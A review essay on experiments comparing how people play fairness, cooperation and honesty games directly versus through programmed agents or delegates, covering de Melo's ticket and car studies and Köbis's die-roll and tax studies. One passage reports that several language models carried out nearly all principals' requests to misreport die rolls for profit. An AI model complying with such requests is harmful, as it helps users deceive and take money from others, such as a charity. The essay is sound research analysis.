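# Why people program agents more fairly than they would act themselves

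## The games, and the two ways of playing them

People can now leave some of their dealings with others to software that negotiates, drives or manages a shared electricity supply, and researchers have studied how people tell that software to behave. Suppose someone has 20 lottery tickets to divide with a stranger. She might offer 6 if she divides them herself, but program a computer agent to offer the same stranger 8.

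She is the principal, the person on whose behalf an agent acts. The agent, or delegate, may be a program or another person. A principal might want her delegate to be fairer than she is for several reasons, though she does not always want this. In other experiments, especially where cheating is profitable, people ask their delegates to behave worse than they would themselves. When she does ask for more fairness, perhaps writing the instruction makes her think, so that it comes closer to her considered preference, meaning what she would choose after reflection and still endorse afterwards. Perhaps she picks the instruction that makes her look good, to other people or to herself. She may also find it easier to be generous when she writes the instruction at some distance from the moment when she has to give something up. Or using an agent may change the situation itself, because she cannot revise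 her plan midway and because different ideas of what is proper come into play.

Most of the evidence that bears on these explanations comes from a few small games that people play for money.

### Dividing a sum

In the ultimatum game, a proposer offers part of a sum to a responder, who accepts or refuses. If the proposer offers 6 tickets out of 20 and the responder accepts, the proposer keeps 14 and the responder gets 6. If the responder refuses, both get nothing. A responder who cared only about tickets would take any offer above zero, and a proposer who knew this would offer a single ticket. In practice, proposers usually offer 40 to 50 per cent of the sum, and responders usually refuse offers of around 20 per cent, according to *Social decisions and fairness change when people's interests are represented* (de Melo, Marsella and Gratch, 2018).

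In the impunity game, the responder can refuse an offer but cannot reduce the proposer's share. If she offers 6 and he refuses, he loses the 6 and she still keeps her 14. In the dictator game, the responder has no decision to make, and the proposer's division is final. A proposer may make a generous offer in the ultimatum game because she is fair or because she fears a refusal, but fear of losing her own share cannot explain a generous offer in the other two games.

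De Melo and his co-authors use the usual definition in behavioural economics, which counts people as fair if they act on a norm of fairness. A fair proposer or dictator offers close to 10 of the 20 tickets, and a fair responder refuses offers well below that. A fair choice is not always a prosocial one, which means giving something up to benefit others. A responder who refuses 3 tickets in the ultimatum game is fair by this definition, but the refusal benefits nobody, because the responder gives up 3 tickets and the proposer loses 17. So when an experiment finds that people's delegates are "fairer" because they refuse more low offers, the players may well end up with fewer tickets.

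### Cooperating

In three other games, two players each decide whether to cooperate without knowing what the other will do. The table shows the payoffs, with the player's own first.

| | Prisoner's dilemma | Stag hunt | Snowdrift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | 5, 5 | 8, 8 | 4, 4 |
| Only you cooperate | 1, 8 | 1, 5 | 2, 6 |
| Only the other cooperates | 8, 1 | 5, 1 | 6, 2 |
| Neither cooperates | 3, 3 | 5, 5 | 0, 0 |

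The prisoner's dilemma payoffs and the payoff of 8 for joint cooperation in the stag hunt come from the online experiment in *Generative AI Triggers Welfare-Reducing Decisions in Humans* (2024). The other numbers are illustrations.

In the prisoner's dilemma, a player earns more by refusing to cooperate, whether the other player cooperates (8 units rather than 5) or not (3 rather than 1). Yet both earn more if both cooperate than if both refuse. Cooperation is prosocial because it helps the other player at one's own expense. Someone who cooperates with a cooperator gives up 3 units, and the other player gains 4.

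The stag hunt takes its name from hunters who can catch a stag only together, while each can catch a hare alone. Cooperating is the best reply to a cooperator, so even a selfish player will cooperate if she is confident enough that the other will. With these payoffs, a player who cares only about her average earnings should hunt the stag if she thinks the chance that the other will do so is above four in seven. *Prosocial learning agents solve generalized Stag Hunts better than selfish ones* (2017) describes a "weak-link" version for larger groups, in which everyone chooses a level of effort. The best outcome needs full effort from all, but any level that all of them share is an equilibrium, meaning that nobody gains by changing course alone. Cooperating in a stag hunt helps the other player and leaves the cooperator worse off only if the other doesn't cooperate. A delegate that cooperates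 there may therefore reflect trust more than generosity.

In Snowdrift, also called chicken, two drivers are stuck on a blocked road. Each gains 6 if the road is cleared, but the digging takes 4 off the payoff of a driver who does it alone, or 2 off each if both dig. If the other driver digs, a driver does better by staying in the car (6 against 4). If the other stays in his car, a driver does better by digging (2 against 0). The fair outcome is that both dig. Joining a driver who is already digging is prosocial, because it lowers one's own payoff by 2 and raises his by 2, whereas a driver who digs alone is choosing the better of two low payoffs for himself.

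In the collective-risk dilemma, a group has to pay now to avert a later loss, as in climate policy. Fernández Domingos, Terrucha and colleagues (2022), in *Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma*, put people in groups of six and gave each person 40 units. In each of ten rounds, every player paid 0, 2 or 4 units into a common account. If the account reached 120 units, all players kept what they had left; otherwise, they had a 90 per cent chance of losing it all.

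The fair contribution is half of a player's units. If all six players pay 2 in every round, the account reaches exactly 120 and each keeps 20. If one pays nothing and the others still pay 2 a round, the account reaches only 100, and the free rider keeps 4 units on average (a tenth of 40) and the others 2 each. If the other five make up the shortfall by paying 24 each, the group succeeds, the free rider keeps 40, and they keep 16 each. A group can reach its target with very unequal contributions, so a higher success rate does not by itself show that individuals played more fairly.

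The size of the risk also affects how much a fair contribution reveals about a player's motives. *Humans program artificial delegates to accurately solve collective-risk dilemmas but lack precision* (Terrucha, Fernández Domingos and colleagues, 2025) used groups of four, a target of 80 and a risk of 50 per cent. A player whose three partners each contribute 20 can contribute 20 herself and keep 20 for certain, or contribute nothing, so that the group misses its target, and have an even chance of keeping 40. Both choices leave her with 20 on average. At a risk of 90 per cent, self-interest already favours contributing her share when the others contribute theirs, so a fair contribution is weaker evidence of concern for the group.

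### Acting now, or saying beforehand what to do

In direct play, people make each choice themselves when it arises. For example, a responder sees an offer of 3 tickets and accepts or refuses it. *The strategy versus the direct-response method* (Brandts and Charness, 2011) contrasts this with the strategy method, in which the responder decides in advance what to do in every possible situation. With 20 tickets there are 21 possible offers, from 0 to 20. The responder marks each one "accept" or "refuse" before seeing the proposer's offer, and the experimenter then applies the answer for that offer. The procedure involves no agent. Economists like it because it reveals a person's whole plan, while direct play reveals only her response to the one offer she received. They disagree about whether the strategy method also changes what people choose.

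Instructing an agent can be very similar to using the strategy method. In one experiment, de Melo and colleagues compared direct play, the strategy method and an agent. Both the people with an agent and those using the strategy method gave an answer for every possible offer. The first group did so to customise an agent that would represent them, and the second to report their decisions in advance. A proposer in a one-round game gives the agent only a single number, just as she would enter one herself if she played directly.

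Instructions can also leave much unspecified. *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025) compared four forms of instruction in a task that tests honesty. In each of ten rounds, a person sees a die roll, reports the number, and earns as many cents as she reports. She can cheat by reporting a higher number than she saw, or have a delegate do it for her.

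- With a rule, the principal states what the delegate should report for each of the six faces. To cheat she has to write, in effect, "when the die shows 2, report 6".
- With examples, she picks one of three sets of past rolls and reports, and the delegate carries on in the same manner. One set is honest, one always reports a six, and one sometimes reports too much.
- With a goal, she turns a dial with seven settings from "maximize accuracy" to "maximize profit". The ten rolls added up to 35. The dial fixed a total between 35 and the maximum of 60, and the program altered individual reports until they reached it.
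- With a prompt, she writes what she wants in her own words, for a language model such as GPT-4 or for another person.

The forms differ in how much the principal has to spell out. A principal who writes dishonest rules has to specify each false report, while one who turns a dial towards profit never has to mention a false report. A prompt can be as exact or as vague as its writer likes.

The other games use the same forms. In a negotiation over a consignment of mobile phones, de Melo and his co-authors had sellers teach an agent by example. The sellers responded to three sample offers for each of seven rounds, and the researchers told them that the agent would work out the rest by machine learning. Fernández Domingos and colleagues used a rule with five settings. The principal chose a first contribution, a threshold, and how much to contribute when the other players' total in the previous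 round was above, equal to or below that threshold. For example, an agent with a threshold of 10 that contributes 4 below it and nothing otherwise makes up for other people's shortfalls. Another group in the same study adopted a rule someone else had written, by picking one of five ready-made agents. The experimenters listed these by letter so that no name would hint at fairness. Nobody in either group could change an agent during the game. Terrucha and colleagues allowed changes, but only between a first game and a second that the players had not expected.

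### Whether to delegate, what to instruct, and how to treat other people's agents

This research involves three decisions that are easy to confuse: whether to use a delegate at all, what to tell it to do, and how to behave when the other side has sent one. The claim that people program agents more fairly than they act concerns only the second. Han, Leibo and colleagues (2026), in *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence*, discuss fairer play through agents, dishonest instructions and the exploitation of artificial partners together in an overview of delegation. The topics are related, but a finding about one can mislead if readers apply it to another.

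*Choose Your Agent* (2026) compares voluntary delegation with agents that only advise or coach a negotiator, so it is relevant to when people are willing to hand over control. That willingness can also distort a study of instructions. If people who want to cheat are keener than others to use an agent, agents will receive more dishonest instructions even if delegating makes nobody more willing to cheat. Köbis and colleagues addressed this by running the die task twice. In the first study, people in the delegation groups had to delegate. In the second, they could choose, and about half delegated. The first study gives the cleaner comparison because participants didn't choose whether to delegate.

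How people treat other people's agents is a separate question. *Social Preferences Toward Humans and Machines* (von Schenk, Klockmann and Köbis, 2023) found that people show more concern for a machine partner when they know a human receives its earnings. *Adverse reactions to the use of large language models in social interactions* (Dvorak, Stumpf and colleagues, 2025) measured two of the three decisions: whether participants handed their moves to ChatGPT, and how they behaved towards a player whose moves ChatGPT was making. Participants instructed the model at most by answering seven either-or questions about themselves, such as "Selfishness or Altruism", so the study shows little about what people ask of a delegate.

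*Do As I Say, Not As I Do* (de Melo, Marsella and Gratch, 2016) varied independently whether the proposer used an agent and whether the responder did. People offered more through their own agent and less to somebody else's, so a study that changed both at once could have found no effect. The collective-risk experiment of Fernández Domingos and his colleagues did change both at once, because every member of the groups that delegated played through an agent. Its result therefore mixes what people ask of their own agents with how they expect other people's agents to behave.

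### Different people in each condition

In most of these experiments, researchers randomly assign each participant either to play directly or to program an agent, then compare the two groups. If the same person did both, her first choice could affect her second. Someone who had just offered 6 tickets by hand might program her agent to offer 6 to be consistent, or to offer a different number because she had guessed what the experimenters were after. Separate groups avoid this problem, and random assignment makes them alike on average in everything except the way they play, so the difference between their average choices estimates the effect of programming an agent. *Strategy vs. direct-response method* applies the same logic to the strategy method, with more than 8,000 people in separate conditions.

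The price is that nobody sees an individual change. In the 2018 study, proposers offered 7.2 tickets on average through an agent and 6.4 directly. Every proposer might offer nearly one ticket more through an agent. Equally, one in ten might offer eight more and the rest exactly the same, or three in ten might offer four more while one in ten offers four fewer. All of these produce a gap of about 0.8, and the averages cannot tell them apart. The woman who offers 6 by hand and 8 through her agent is thus a way of picturing a difference between groups, and no one in the experiment is known to have done what she does. (Each participant did play both the ultimatum and the impunity game, so the study can follow individuals from one game to the other, though not from direct play to an agent.)

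In their third study, Köbis and his co-authors had the same 390 people write instructions for a human delegate and for a machine and also do the die task themselves, rather than splitting them into separate groups. This design can show whether a person asks a delegate to do something she would not do herself. However, each of her answers may influence the next, a problem that separate groups avoid.

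## Experiments in which people instruct agents more fairly than they act

Much of the evidence that people instruct agents more fairly than they act comes from de Melo and colleagues, whose 2018 article reports four experiments. They recruited participants on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do short tasks for pay, and accepted only US workers with a good record on the site. Each participant received $2, and their winnings in the games gave them a chance at a $30 prize.

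### Offers

In the first experiment, 197 people acted as proposers. Each divided 20 tickets in one round of the ultimatum game and another 20 in one round of the impunity game, where the proposer keeps their share even if the other player refuses the offer. Some made their offers directly, and others programmed an agent before the game started.

The researchers told participants that the responder was either another participant or an agent acting for one, but the same script produced every response. It accepted every offer of 10 tickets or more, three-quarters of offers of 8 or 9, and a quarter of offers between 4 and 7, and it refused the rest. To make the story believable, the researchers had participants wait 30 to 45 seconds while they supposedly connected to a server that would match them with other people. The deception matters little for comparing agents with direct play, since both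 groups heard the same story and neither knew the script.

Averaged over the two games, people offered 7.22 tickets through an agent and 6.39 directly, a gap of 0.83 tickets, or about 4 per cent of the sum. If agents made no difference, a gap at least this large would still occur by chance in about 4 experiments out of 100 (p = .043), just under the usual threshold of 5 in 100. The standard errors in the article imply a 95 per cent confidence interval from almost zero to about 1.6 tickets. The result is therefore some evidence that people offer more through an agent, but it gives very little indication of how much more.

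A 2016 conference paper by de Melo and colleagues very probably describes the same experiment as the 2018 article, so it would be a mistake to count them as two experiments, although neither publication mentions an overlap. The conference paper reports that 194 proposers offered an average of 7.09 tickets through an agent and 6.33 directly (p = .042). Both publications have the same games, prizes, cover story and average ultimatum offer (8.27 tickets), and the participants' ages and sexes are almost identical. The other averages differ slightly, which three extra participants and a different statistical analysis could explain.

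Using an agent affected offers much less than people's general inclination to cooperate or the rules of the game did. Before the games in the 2016 paper, participants took a standard test of this inclination, which is called social value orientation. Those classed as cooperators offered 8.01 tickets and the rest offered 5.41. That gap of 2.6 tickets is more than three times the gap between agents and direct play. The rules of the game mattered just as much. In the 2018 figures, people offered 8.27 tickets in the ultimatum game and 5.34 in the impunity game.

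The 2016 analysis found no reliable sign that programming an agent raised offers mainly in the ultimatum game, where the recipient can refuse (p = .489). That pattern would be expected if programming an agent simply made people more worried about a refusal. But an experiment of this size could easily miss a modest difference between the games.

### Refusals

The results for responders are stronger. In the second experiment of the 2018 article, 198 people received only unfair offers, of 2 or 3 tickets out of 20, again from a script. The people with an agent told it how to answer every possible offer.

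Those people both had an agent and decided in advance about offers they might never receive, so this comparison can't separate the two effects. De Melo and colleagues therefore ran a third experiment, with 300 people, and added a group that had no agent but filled in the same list of offers in advance, a procedure called the strategy method.

In a further experiment with 145 people, one group used the list to instruct a computer agent and another used it to instruct a fellow participant (de Melo, Marsella and Gratch, *Increasing Fairness by Delegating Decisions to Autonomous Agents*, 2017). The delegate had no stake in the outcome, since all the tickets it earned went to the person who instructed it. The sample size and results match none of the four experiments in the 2018 article, so these were probably different people.

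The table shows the share of unfair offers that responders accepted, averaged over the ultimatum and impunity games.

| Experiment | Computer agent | Human delegate | Strategy method | Direct play |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second experiment, 198 people | 39% | – | – | 62% |
| Third experiment, 300 people | 45% | – | 46% | 60% |
| Experiment with human delegates, 145 people | 37% | 38% | – | 53% |

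Responders with a computer agent accepted fewer unfair offers in all three experiments, by 23, 15 and 16 percentage points. The first gap would very rarely arise by chance (p < .001). The evidence for the second is weaker (p = .018, after correction for multiple comparisons), and in the 2017 experiment the overall test of the three groups gave p = .022. Three results in the same direction are still much better evidence than the single result for proposers, though one team obtained all three, using nearly the same procedure and the same very low offers.

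In the middle columns, responders refused about as often when they wrote down their answers in advance (the strategy method) as when they programmed an agent, and instructing a human delegate had about the same effect as programming a computer. So the effect doesn't seem to need a machine, or even a delegate. But the results don't quite rule out an effect of the agent itself. The third experiment had about 100 people in each group, so the researchers could have missed a rise or fall in acceptance of some ten points compared with the strategy method.

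### A harder bargain

For the fourth experiment, de Melo and colleagues switched to a negotiation over the sale of mobile phones, which looks more like ordinary business. The 96 participants, all sellers, had to agree with a buyer on the price, the length of the warranty and the length of the financing contract, each of which had nine levels. The seller's best possible deal was worth 760 points, including 400 for the price. Sellers received lottery tickets for their points, but got none if they reached no agreement.

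The buyer was a script that conceded little. Its first offer was worth 30 points to the seller, and its sixth and final offer was worth 140. The negotiation then ended, though sellers did not know the number of rounds in advance. Some sellers negotiated directly, while others taught an agent by example.

Sellers with an agent reached agreement 23 per cent of the time, against 44 per cent in direct play (p = .036). They also conceded less, lowering their demands by an average of 80 points between the first round and the last, while direct negotiators lowered theirs by 266 (p < .001). In the last round, demands stood at 484 points through an agent and 307 in direct play (p = .005). As with the offers, the main result, here the agreement rate, is only just significant, but the other two measures make it fairly safe to conclude that sellers bargained harder through an agent.

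It is less clear that they did so out of fairness. The sellers' final demands were above the midpoint of 380 points (half of 760) through an agent and below it in direct play. Neither demand is obviously the fair one, because sellers knew that the buyer's payoffs differed from theirs but not what they were. A seller who wants an equal deal and a seller who wants as much as possible will both reject an offer of 140.

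Another difficulty is that the training procedure gave people who taught an agent reason to hold out for better offers, which may explain some of their extra toughness. For each round, they saw three sample offers, one each from a stubborn, a moderate and a generous buyer. The stubborn buyer's samples closely copied the offers that the script would later make, so that the researchers could compare responses to similar offers, but the generous buyer's samples rose to 470 points. Sellers in direct play met a buyer who began at 30 and raised the offers slowly, and they may well have concluded that nothing better was coming.

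### Fairer, but not always kinder

In 2016, De Melo and colleagues expected people using agents to be fairer, which is not the same as more generous, and predicted that responders would accept fewer unfair offers. Later experiments confirmed this prediction.

The cost can be large. Suppose that the 23-point gap in the second experiment was the same in both games. Then, out of every 100 unfair offers in the ultimatum game, people with agents would refuse 23 that people in direct play would accept. Each refusal destroys all 20 tickets, so the 23 refusals destroy 460. Around 400 of these would have gone to the proposers and around 60 to the responders themselves. (In the experiment no proposer lost anything, because the proposers did not exist.)

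In the impunity game, a responder who accepts 3 tickets ends up 14 behind the proposer, who keeps 17. If she refuses, the proposer still keeps 17 and she gets nothing, so the gap widens to 17. By the usual definition, she has acted on a norm of fairness, but her refusal makes the outcome less equal and cannot punish the proposer. Perhaps she values the protest for its own sake, but it is hard to see how anybody else gains from it.

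De Melo and colleagues concede that refusals waste resources, but argue that agents will raise social welfare in the long run because responders will reject fewer offers, presumably once proposers have learned to offer more. That could happen, but an experiment with scripted proposers who always offer 2 or 3 tickets cannot test it.

Proposers also seem to have an incentive to offer more even without agents. A proposer who offers 3 tickets keeps 17 if the responder accepts. An equal split that everyone accepts gives him 10, so the low offer earns as much on average only if responders accept it 59 per cent of the time (10 divided by 17). They accepted about 32 per cent of low offers in the ultimatum games of the second and third experiments, and 19 per cent in the 2017 experiment, with all groups combined. Even in direct play, low offers probably earned proposers less than equal ones. More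 frequent refusals would therefore lead proposers to offer more only if they noticed the increase and had not noticed how often low offers were already refused.

Hard bargaining can be interpreted as either fair or unfair. Grosz, Kraus and Talman found in 2004 that people made more demands through an agent than in person in a negotiation game. In the introduction to their 2018 article, de Melo and colleagues list this among the studies in which people program agents to be less fair. Later in the article, they cite it to support their prediction that sellers with agents would be tougher on an unfair buyer, which they treat as a sign of more fairness. Both interpretations are possible because tough demands against a stingy opponent move the deal towards equality up to a point, and past that point they are ordinary self-interest. To distinguish the two, an experiment needs a generous buyer as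 well as a stingy one, because only a fair seller would demand less from the generous buyer.

Azaria, Richardson and Rosenfeld found a similar pattern in an experiment that de Melo and colleagues discuss. In a game where players could trust each other and take revenge when someone abused that trust, people who used agents were no more trusting than people who played directly, and they took slightly more revenge. The comparison is imperfect because agents played only against agents and people only against people. Still, it doesn't support the idea that programming agents makes people kinder in general.

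### Air conditioning in self-driving cars

A prisoner's dilemma is a better test of kindness because cooperating in it is prosocial. In 2019 the same three researchers published *Human Cooperation When Acting Through Autonomous Machines*, which reports five experiments on such a dilemma. These experiments are by far the team's largest body of evidence, with 1,225 participants in total according to the USC Institute for Creative Technologies' *Programming Autonomous Machines Ahead of Time Promotes Selfless Decision Making* (2019).

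In the dilemma, a participant's car comes to a stop, and she chooses between running the air conditioner for her own comfort and leaving it off for the sake of the environment, which is the cooperative choice. Pacific Standard's *Will Autonomous Vehicles Make Us Better People?* describes the first experiment, in which 96 American participants each played with three other people. They made the choice ten times, simultaneously and without talking to each other. Half decided in the moment, as drivers, and half programmed an autonomous vehicle in advance. Those who programmed the vehicle turned the air conditioning off significantly more often.

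The four other experiments varied the situation to find out what the effect depends on. In one, the 2019 study traced the effect to attention. The immediate selfish reward was less prominent in the minds of people who were programming a vehicle, and this led them to cooperate more. Explanations of the effect differ on whether these people saw the choice more clearly or merely felt it less.

Cosmos' *User-programmed autonomous vehicles favour cooperation over competition* describes the third experiment, in which participants could change the program after their first choice. They still cooperated more than drivers did. The option to revise matters because someone who programs a vehicle once for all ten rounds can't retaliate when the others run their air conditioners, and that alone might sustain cooperation in the programmed groups. Since the effect persisted when people could revise, the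 inability to react is unlikely to be the full explanation.

In another experiment, participants learned whether the other players were behaving competitively or cooperatively, and this experience influenced how they programmed their vehicles. This limits what one can predict from the average effect, because a driver who has spent years among inconsiderate drivers may program her car differently from one who hasn't.

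The USC Institute for Creative Technologies reports that people also cooperated more through a machine in the last variation, an abstract version of the dilemma without cars. This suggests that the effect does not depend on the story about driving and the environment, which could bring out people's better intentions when they program a vehicle. Cosmos adds that the effect in the first experiment did not depend on participants' social values. This agrees with the 2016 ticket experiment, in which social value orientation predicted how much people offered but did not reliably predict how much an agent changed their offers (p = .117).

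In the U.S. Army's *Pre-programming autonomous machines promotes selfless decision-making*, Gratch described the findings as a surprise and recalled that earlier work on human intermediaries had led the researchers to expect people to act more selfishly through machines. The surprise cannot have been complete, because their own earlier experiments with tickets had already pointed towards more fairness.

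The vehicle experiments are stronger evidence about generosity than the ticket offers are. There are five of them, with more participants in total, and the cooperative choice leaves the person who makes it worse off. Their results also agree with those of the collective-risk game, in which Fernández Domingos and colleagues found that groups reached their target more often when all the members played through agents. However, most of the evidence for kinder instructions comes from choices involving small sums or small inconveniences, some of them only simulated, such as leaving the air conditioning off.

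### Teaching an AI by example

In *Humans Forgo Reward to Instill Fairness into AI*, Treiman, Ho and Kool (2023) studied people whose choices serve as training data. They ran two experiments and preregistered the design and analysis of each. Participants, recruited online through Prolific, were responders in 24 rounds of the ultimatum game. In each round they received an offer of $1 to $6 out of $10. Half the offers supposedly came from an AI and half from another participant. The researchers counted offers of $1 to $3 as unfair.

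In the first experiment, 110 people learned that their choices would train an AI they would meet in a later session, and a picture of a webcam reminded them of this in every round. A control group of 103 people heard nothing about training. The people training the AI refused unfair offers more often than the control group (p = .01), but both groups accepted offers of $4 or more equally often.

Participants may have been acting out of self-interest, since they expected to face the AI again, with a bonus three times as high, and could earn more if it had learned that low offers fail. To test this, Treiman and colleagues repeated the experiment with more than 300 people and added a group whose choices would train an AI that only *other* people would meet. This group refused unfair offers about as often as people training an AI for themselves (p = .69 for the difference), and both groups did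 so more often than the control group (p < .001). Both training groups also accepted fewer of the supposedly fair offers, mainly because their standard had moved closer to an equal split and they turned down more offers of $4.

The training effect on unfair offers was about a third of the standard deviation between individuals in the first experiment and about two-thirds in the second. These experiments, run by researchers outside de Melo's team, replicate the effect, though their estimates of its size differ noticeably.

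Treiman and colleagues conclude that people want to make AI fair even when they have nothing to gain, but they note that participants knew there would be a later session, and those who trained an AI for others may have hoped that others were doing the same for them. The researchers also didn't explain how the AI would learn. Participants who imagined a program that maximises its own earnings had good reason to be strict with it, while those who imagined one that copies human standards could have taught it just as well by being reasonable. In addition, only the training groups saw the webcam picture, which was meant as a reminder. A picture of a camera may make people feel watched, which may improve their behaviour for reasons unrelated to training.

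The AI in these experiments also differed from an ordinary delegate because it would go on to make offers to people, not refuse offers on anyone's behalf. Turning down $2 to teach it something might therefore benefit every later player, whereas a refusal in de Melo's games affected only the round in which it happened. In both lines of research, people held out for more equal shares when they were shaping a machine's behaviour, but they may have done so for different reasons.

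Participants gave up very little money to train the AI to be fair. Only one of the 24 rounds counted for payment, and participants received 5 per cent of what they had earned in it. Accepting an offer of $3 was worth 15 cents if that round counted, or a little over half a cent on average. If all offer sizes were equally common, a person who refused every unfair offer gave up about 5 cents over the whole session. Treiman and colleagues point out that responders accept more unfair offers when the sums are larger, and they leave open whether people would still train an AI to be fair if it cost them a significant amount.

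The same doubt applies to de Melo's ticket games. De Melo and colleagues defend the lottery by citing an unpublished comparison, in which people made the same choices in a dictator game whether they played for lottery tickets or for direct pay. That comparison addresses the form of payment but not its size. Higher stakes could weaken the effect or strengthen it. For example, a responder in direct play might find it harder to reject an actual offer of $200 than to write beforehand that she would reject it, which would widen the gap between the instruction and the act.

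Treiman, Ho and Kool returned to the subject in 2024 to study what happens after training ends. People who had trained an AI went on refusing more unfair offers even when their choices no longer taught it anything, so a wish to instruct the AI cannot explain those refusals. Training had apparently changed how they themselves played. This complicates the comparison between what people instruct and what they do, because instructing an agent can change how people act.

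## Experiments in which people instruct agents more selfishly or less honestly

Before researchers tried software agents in these games, economists had shown that people will use others to act selfishly on their behalf. In 2010, John Hamman, George Loewenstein and Roberto Weber published *Self-Interest through Delegation*, which reports three laboratory experiments with the dictator game. Some participants repeatedly decided how much money to share with a recipient. Others hired another participant as an agent to decide for them. Recipients got significantly less when agents decided, and in many cases close to nothing.

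Sharing could collapse without any principal telling an agent to keep everything. Agents wanted to be hired, and a principal who thought an agent had given too much away could hire a different one for the next round. Köbis and colleagues saw a similar preference when they let principals choose agents for the die-roll task based on their past reports. Principals favoured dishonest agents, human or machine, and were more likely to pick a fully dishonest machine than a fully dishonest person.

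People who instruct an agent have to express their wishes, whereas those who only hire one can leave them unspoken. How explicit they have to be depends on the form of the instruction, and this matters a great deal when the task creates a temptation to lie.

### Cheating on a die roll

The 13 experiments by Köbis and colleagues, with more than 8,000 people, are the strongest evidence that people sometimes ask agents to behave worse than they would themselves. In the first study, with 597 people, about 95 per cent of those who reported their own die rolls were honest, compared with about 75 per cent of those who wrote rules for a program, about 50 per cent of those who chose its training data, and about 15 per cent of those who set a dial between accuracy and profit.

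In the second study, with 801 people, those who chose to delegate were honest at almost the same rates as in the first. Across the two studies, 12 to 16 per cent of the people with the dial were honest.

A drop in the share of honest people from 95 to 15 per cent is very large by the standards of this research, but the design makes a drop much easier to find than a rise. Because 95 per cent of people are already honest when they play directly, delegation could raise that share by at most five percentage points. The task therefore can't show whether some people would use an agent to hold themselves to a higher standard.

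The number of options also affects the figures. Only one of the dial's seven settings leaves every report true, so a person who set it at random would be honest 14 per cent of the time, which is close to the observed figure. People probably did not set the dial at random, but someone who left it near the middle as a reasonable compromise is counted as dishonest along with someone who set out to lie. Köbis and colleagues also analysed the reported numbers instead of sorting people into honest and dishonest, and their main findings held. The results were similar when they relabelled the ends of the dial "not prioritize profit at all" and "fully prioritize profit", so confusion about the word "accuracy" is an unlikely explanation.

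A quarter of the principals who wrote rules cheated, compared with a twentieth of the people who played directly. This surprised the researchers, who had expected the two groups to be about equally honest because writing a dishonest rule is as explicit as telling the lie oneself. Something about delegating lowered honesty even when the instruction was explicit. Perhaps one false rule feels like a single lie, whereas someone cheating in direct play may have to lie ten times, but the experiments didn't test this.

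### Why a vague instruction is easier to live with

People often pass up profitable lies because they don't want to see themselves, or be seen by others, as dishonest. Köbis and colleagues call this the moral cost of cheating. A principal who specifies each false report feels this fully. If she instead sets a dial, she asks only for profit, which is a respectable goal. Because the program works out which rolls to misreport, she can tell herself that she never asked for a lie.

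Their example is a rent-setting program whose maker the US Justice Department sued in 2024, alleging that the program helped landlords fix prices unlawfully. A landlord who used such a program would only have to want higher rents, and would not have to propose a cartel to anybody.

Economists call this kind of latitude moral wiggle room, after a 2007 experiment by Jason Dana, Roberto Weber and Jason Kuang. Some dictators in the experiment could take the larger payment without finding out whether it hurt the other player, and many chose not to find out.

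The results fit this explanation, since participants were less honest the less explicit their instructions had to be. But there is no direct evidence about feelings. The researchers asked participants about their moral emotions after each study, and the answers showed no clear pattern. The forms of instruction also differ in more than vagueness. Someone writing rules has to invent the fraud, while someone using the dial sees "maximize profit" among the settings the experimenters provided and may take it as permission.

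### Prompts and taxes

In the third study, 25 per cent of the written prompts for the die-roll task asked for some cheating, by their writers' own account. That is about the same as for rules and far below the 84 to 88 per cent for the dial. This suggests that room for vagueness is not all that matters, because written prompts also allow it. A writer can ask a delegate to earn as much as possible without mentioning cheating.

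Outside readers judged the prompts more harshly than the writers did, classing 40 per cent as dishonest. Most of the gap came from requests for partial cheating, which the readers saw in 25 per cent of prompts and the writers in only 10 per cent. Some writers may have hidden their intention from themselves or been reluctant to admit it, though readers can also misjudge a loosely worded text. Even 40 per cent is less than half the rate for the dial. People seem to cheat more when they are given a vague option than when they have to find the vague words themselves.

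The people writing instructions asked for about as much cheating from human delegates as from machines (p = .12 for the difference). This matches the finding by de Melo and colleagues that responders were equally strict when acting through a computer and through a person. But across this study and the next, human delegates carried out only about 25 to 40 per cent of the requests for full cheating, although they lost money by refusing. In the die-roll task, GPT-4, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet carried out 98 per cent of such requests, and Llama 3.3 carried out 79 per cent. Newer models have overtaken all four, so these rates are a poor guide to current systems, but this doesn't affect the finding about what people ask for.

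Lying in the die-roll task takes money only from the experimenters, but in the fourth study it took money from a charity. Participants earned money by sorting numbers and then had to declare their income, on which they owed a 35 per cent tax that went to the Red Cross. Every undeclared dollar therefore took 35 cents from the Red Cross, which most participants strongly supported.

Principals intended a machine to declare 82.9 per cent of their income and a human delegate to declare 85.0 per cent. The difference is statistically significant (p = .001) but small, and outside readers could not detect it in the instructions. Köbis and colleagues point out that two percentage points of tax compliance add up to a lot of money across a country. After doing the task themselves and delegating it, 74 per cent of participants in the third and fourth studies said they would rather do it themselves in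 future.

### Four games in one programme

Köbis has since joined Inês Terrucha in a research programme on sharing and cooperation. RC Trust (2026), the German research centre where both work, described the first results, which Terrucha presented at a conference in Japan in June. The preregistered plan calls for 3,200 people to play a dictator game, a prisoner's dilemma, a stag hunt or a snowdrift game. They decide for themselves, have to delegate, or choose whether to delegate. As in the die-roll studies, participants instruct their delegates through rules, goals, training data or prompts.

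Delegating increased prosocial choices in the dictator game but reduced cooperation in the other three games. RC Trust gives no effect sizes, so the shifts could be large or trivial. It also does not separate the results by form of instruction, and setting a dial may have had quite different effects from giving a rule.

The dictator game is the only one of the four games in which the other player makes no choice. In the others, a principal's best choice depends on what she expects her partner to do, so a lower rate of cooperation doesn't necessarily mean that she has become more selfish. In the stag hunt, for example, if delegating makes a player slightly less confident that her partner will cooperate, she may switch to the safe choice even though she cares about her partner as much as before.

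The result for the prisoner's dilemma is harder to reconcile with earlier work, because de Melo and colleagues found *more* cooperation in that game when people programmed a car in advance. Players in the collective-risk game of Fernández Domingos and colleagues also depended on one another, and their groups succeeded more often when they acted through agents. The experiments differ in their payoffs, cover stories and forms of instruction, and any of these could explain the conflicting results.

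In all four games, people were more likely to delegate again if delegating had earned them more money than playing themselves, and less likely if it had earned them less. This could undermine the good result in the dictator game, because principals whose agents gave away more money would earn less, and many might go back to playing themselves. Generous instructions would then become rarer with practice, even if nobody made their instructions less generous. RC Trust does not report whether this happened.

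### Handing over the decision itself

Some people delegate a moral choice mainly to feel or appear less responsible for it, which researchers call responsibility shifting. This motive may explain why people delegate, and it could also affect the instructions they give, but most experiments on it measure only whether people delegate.

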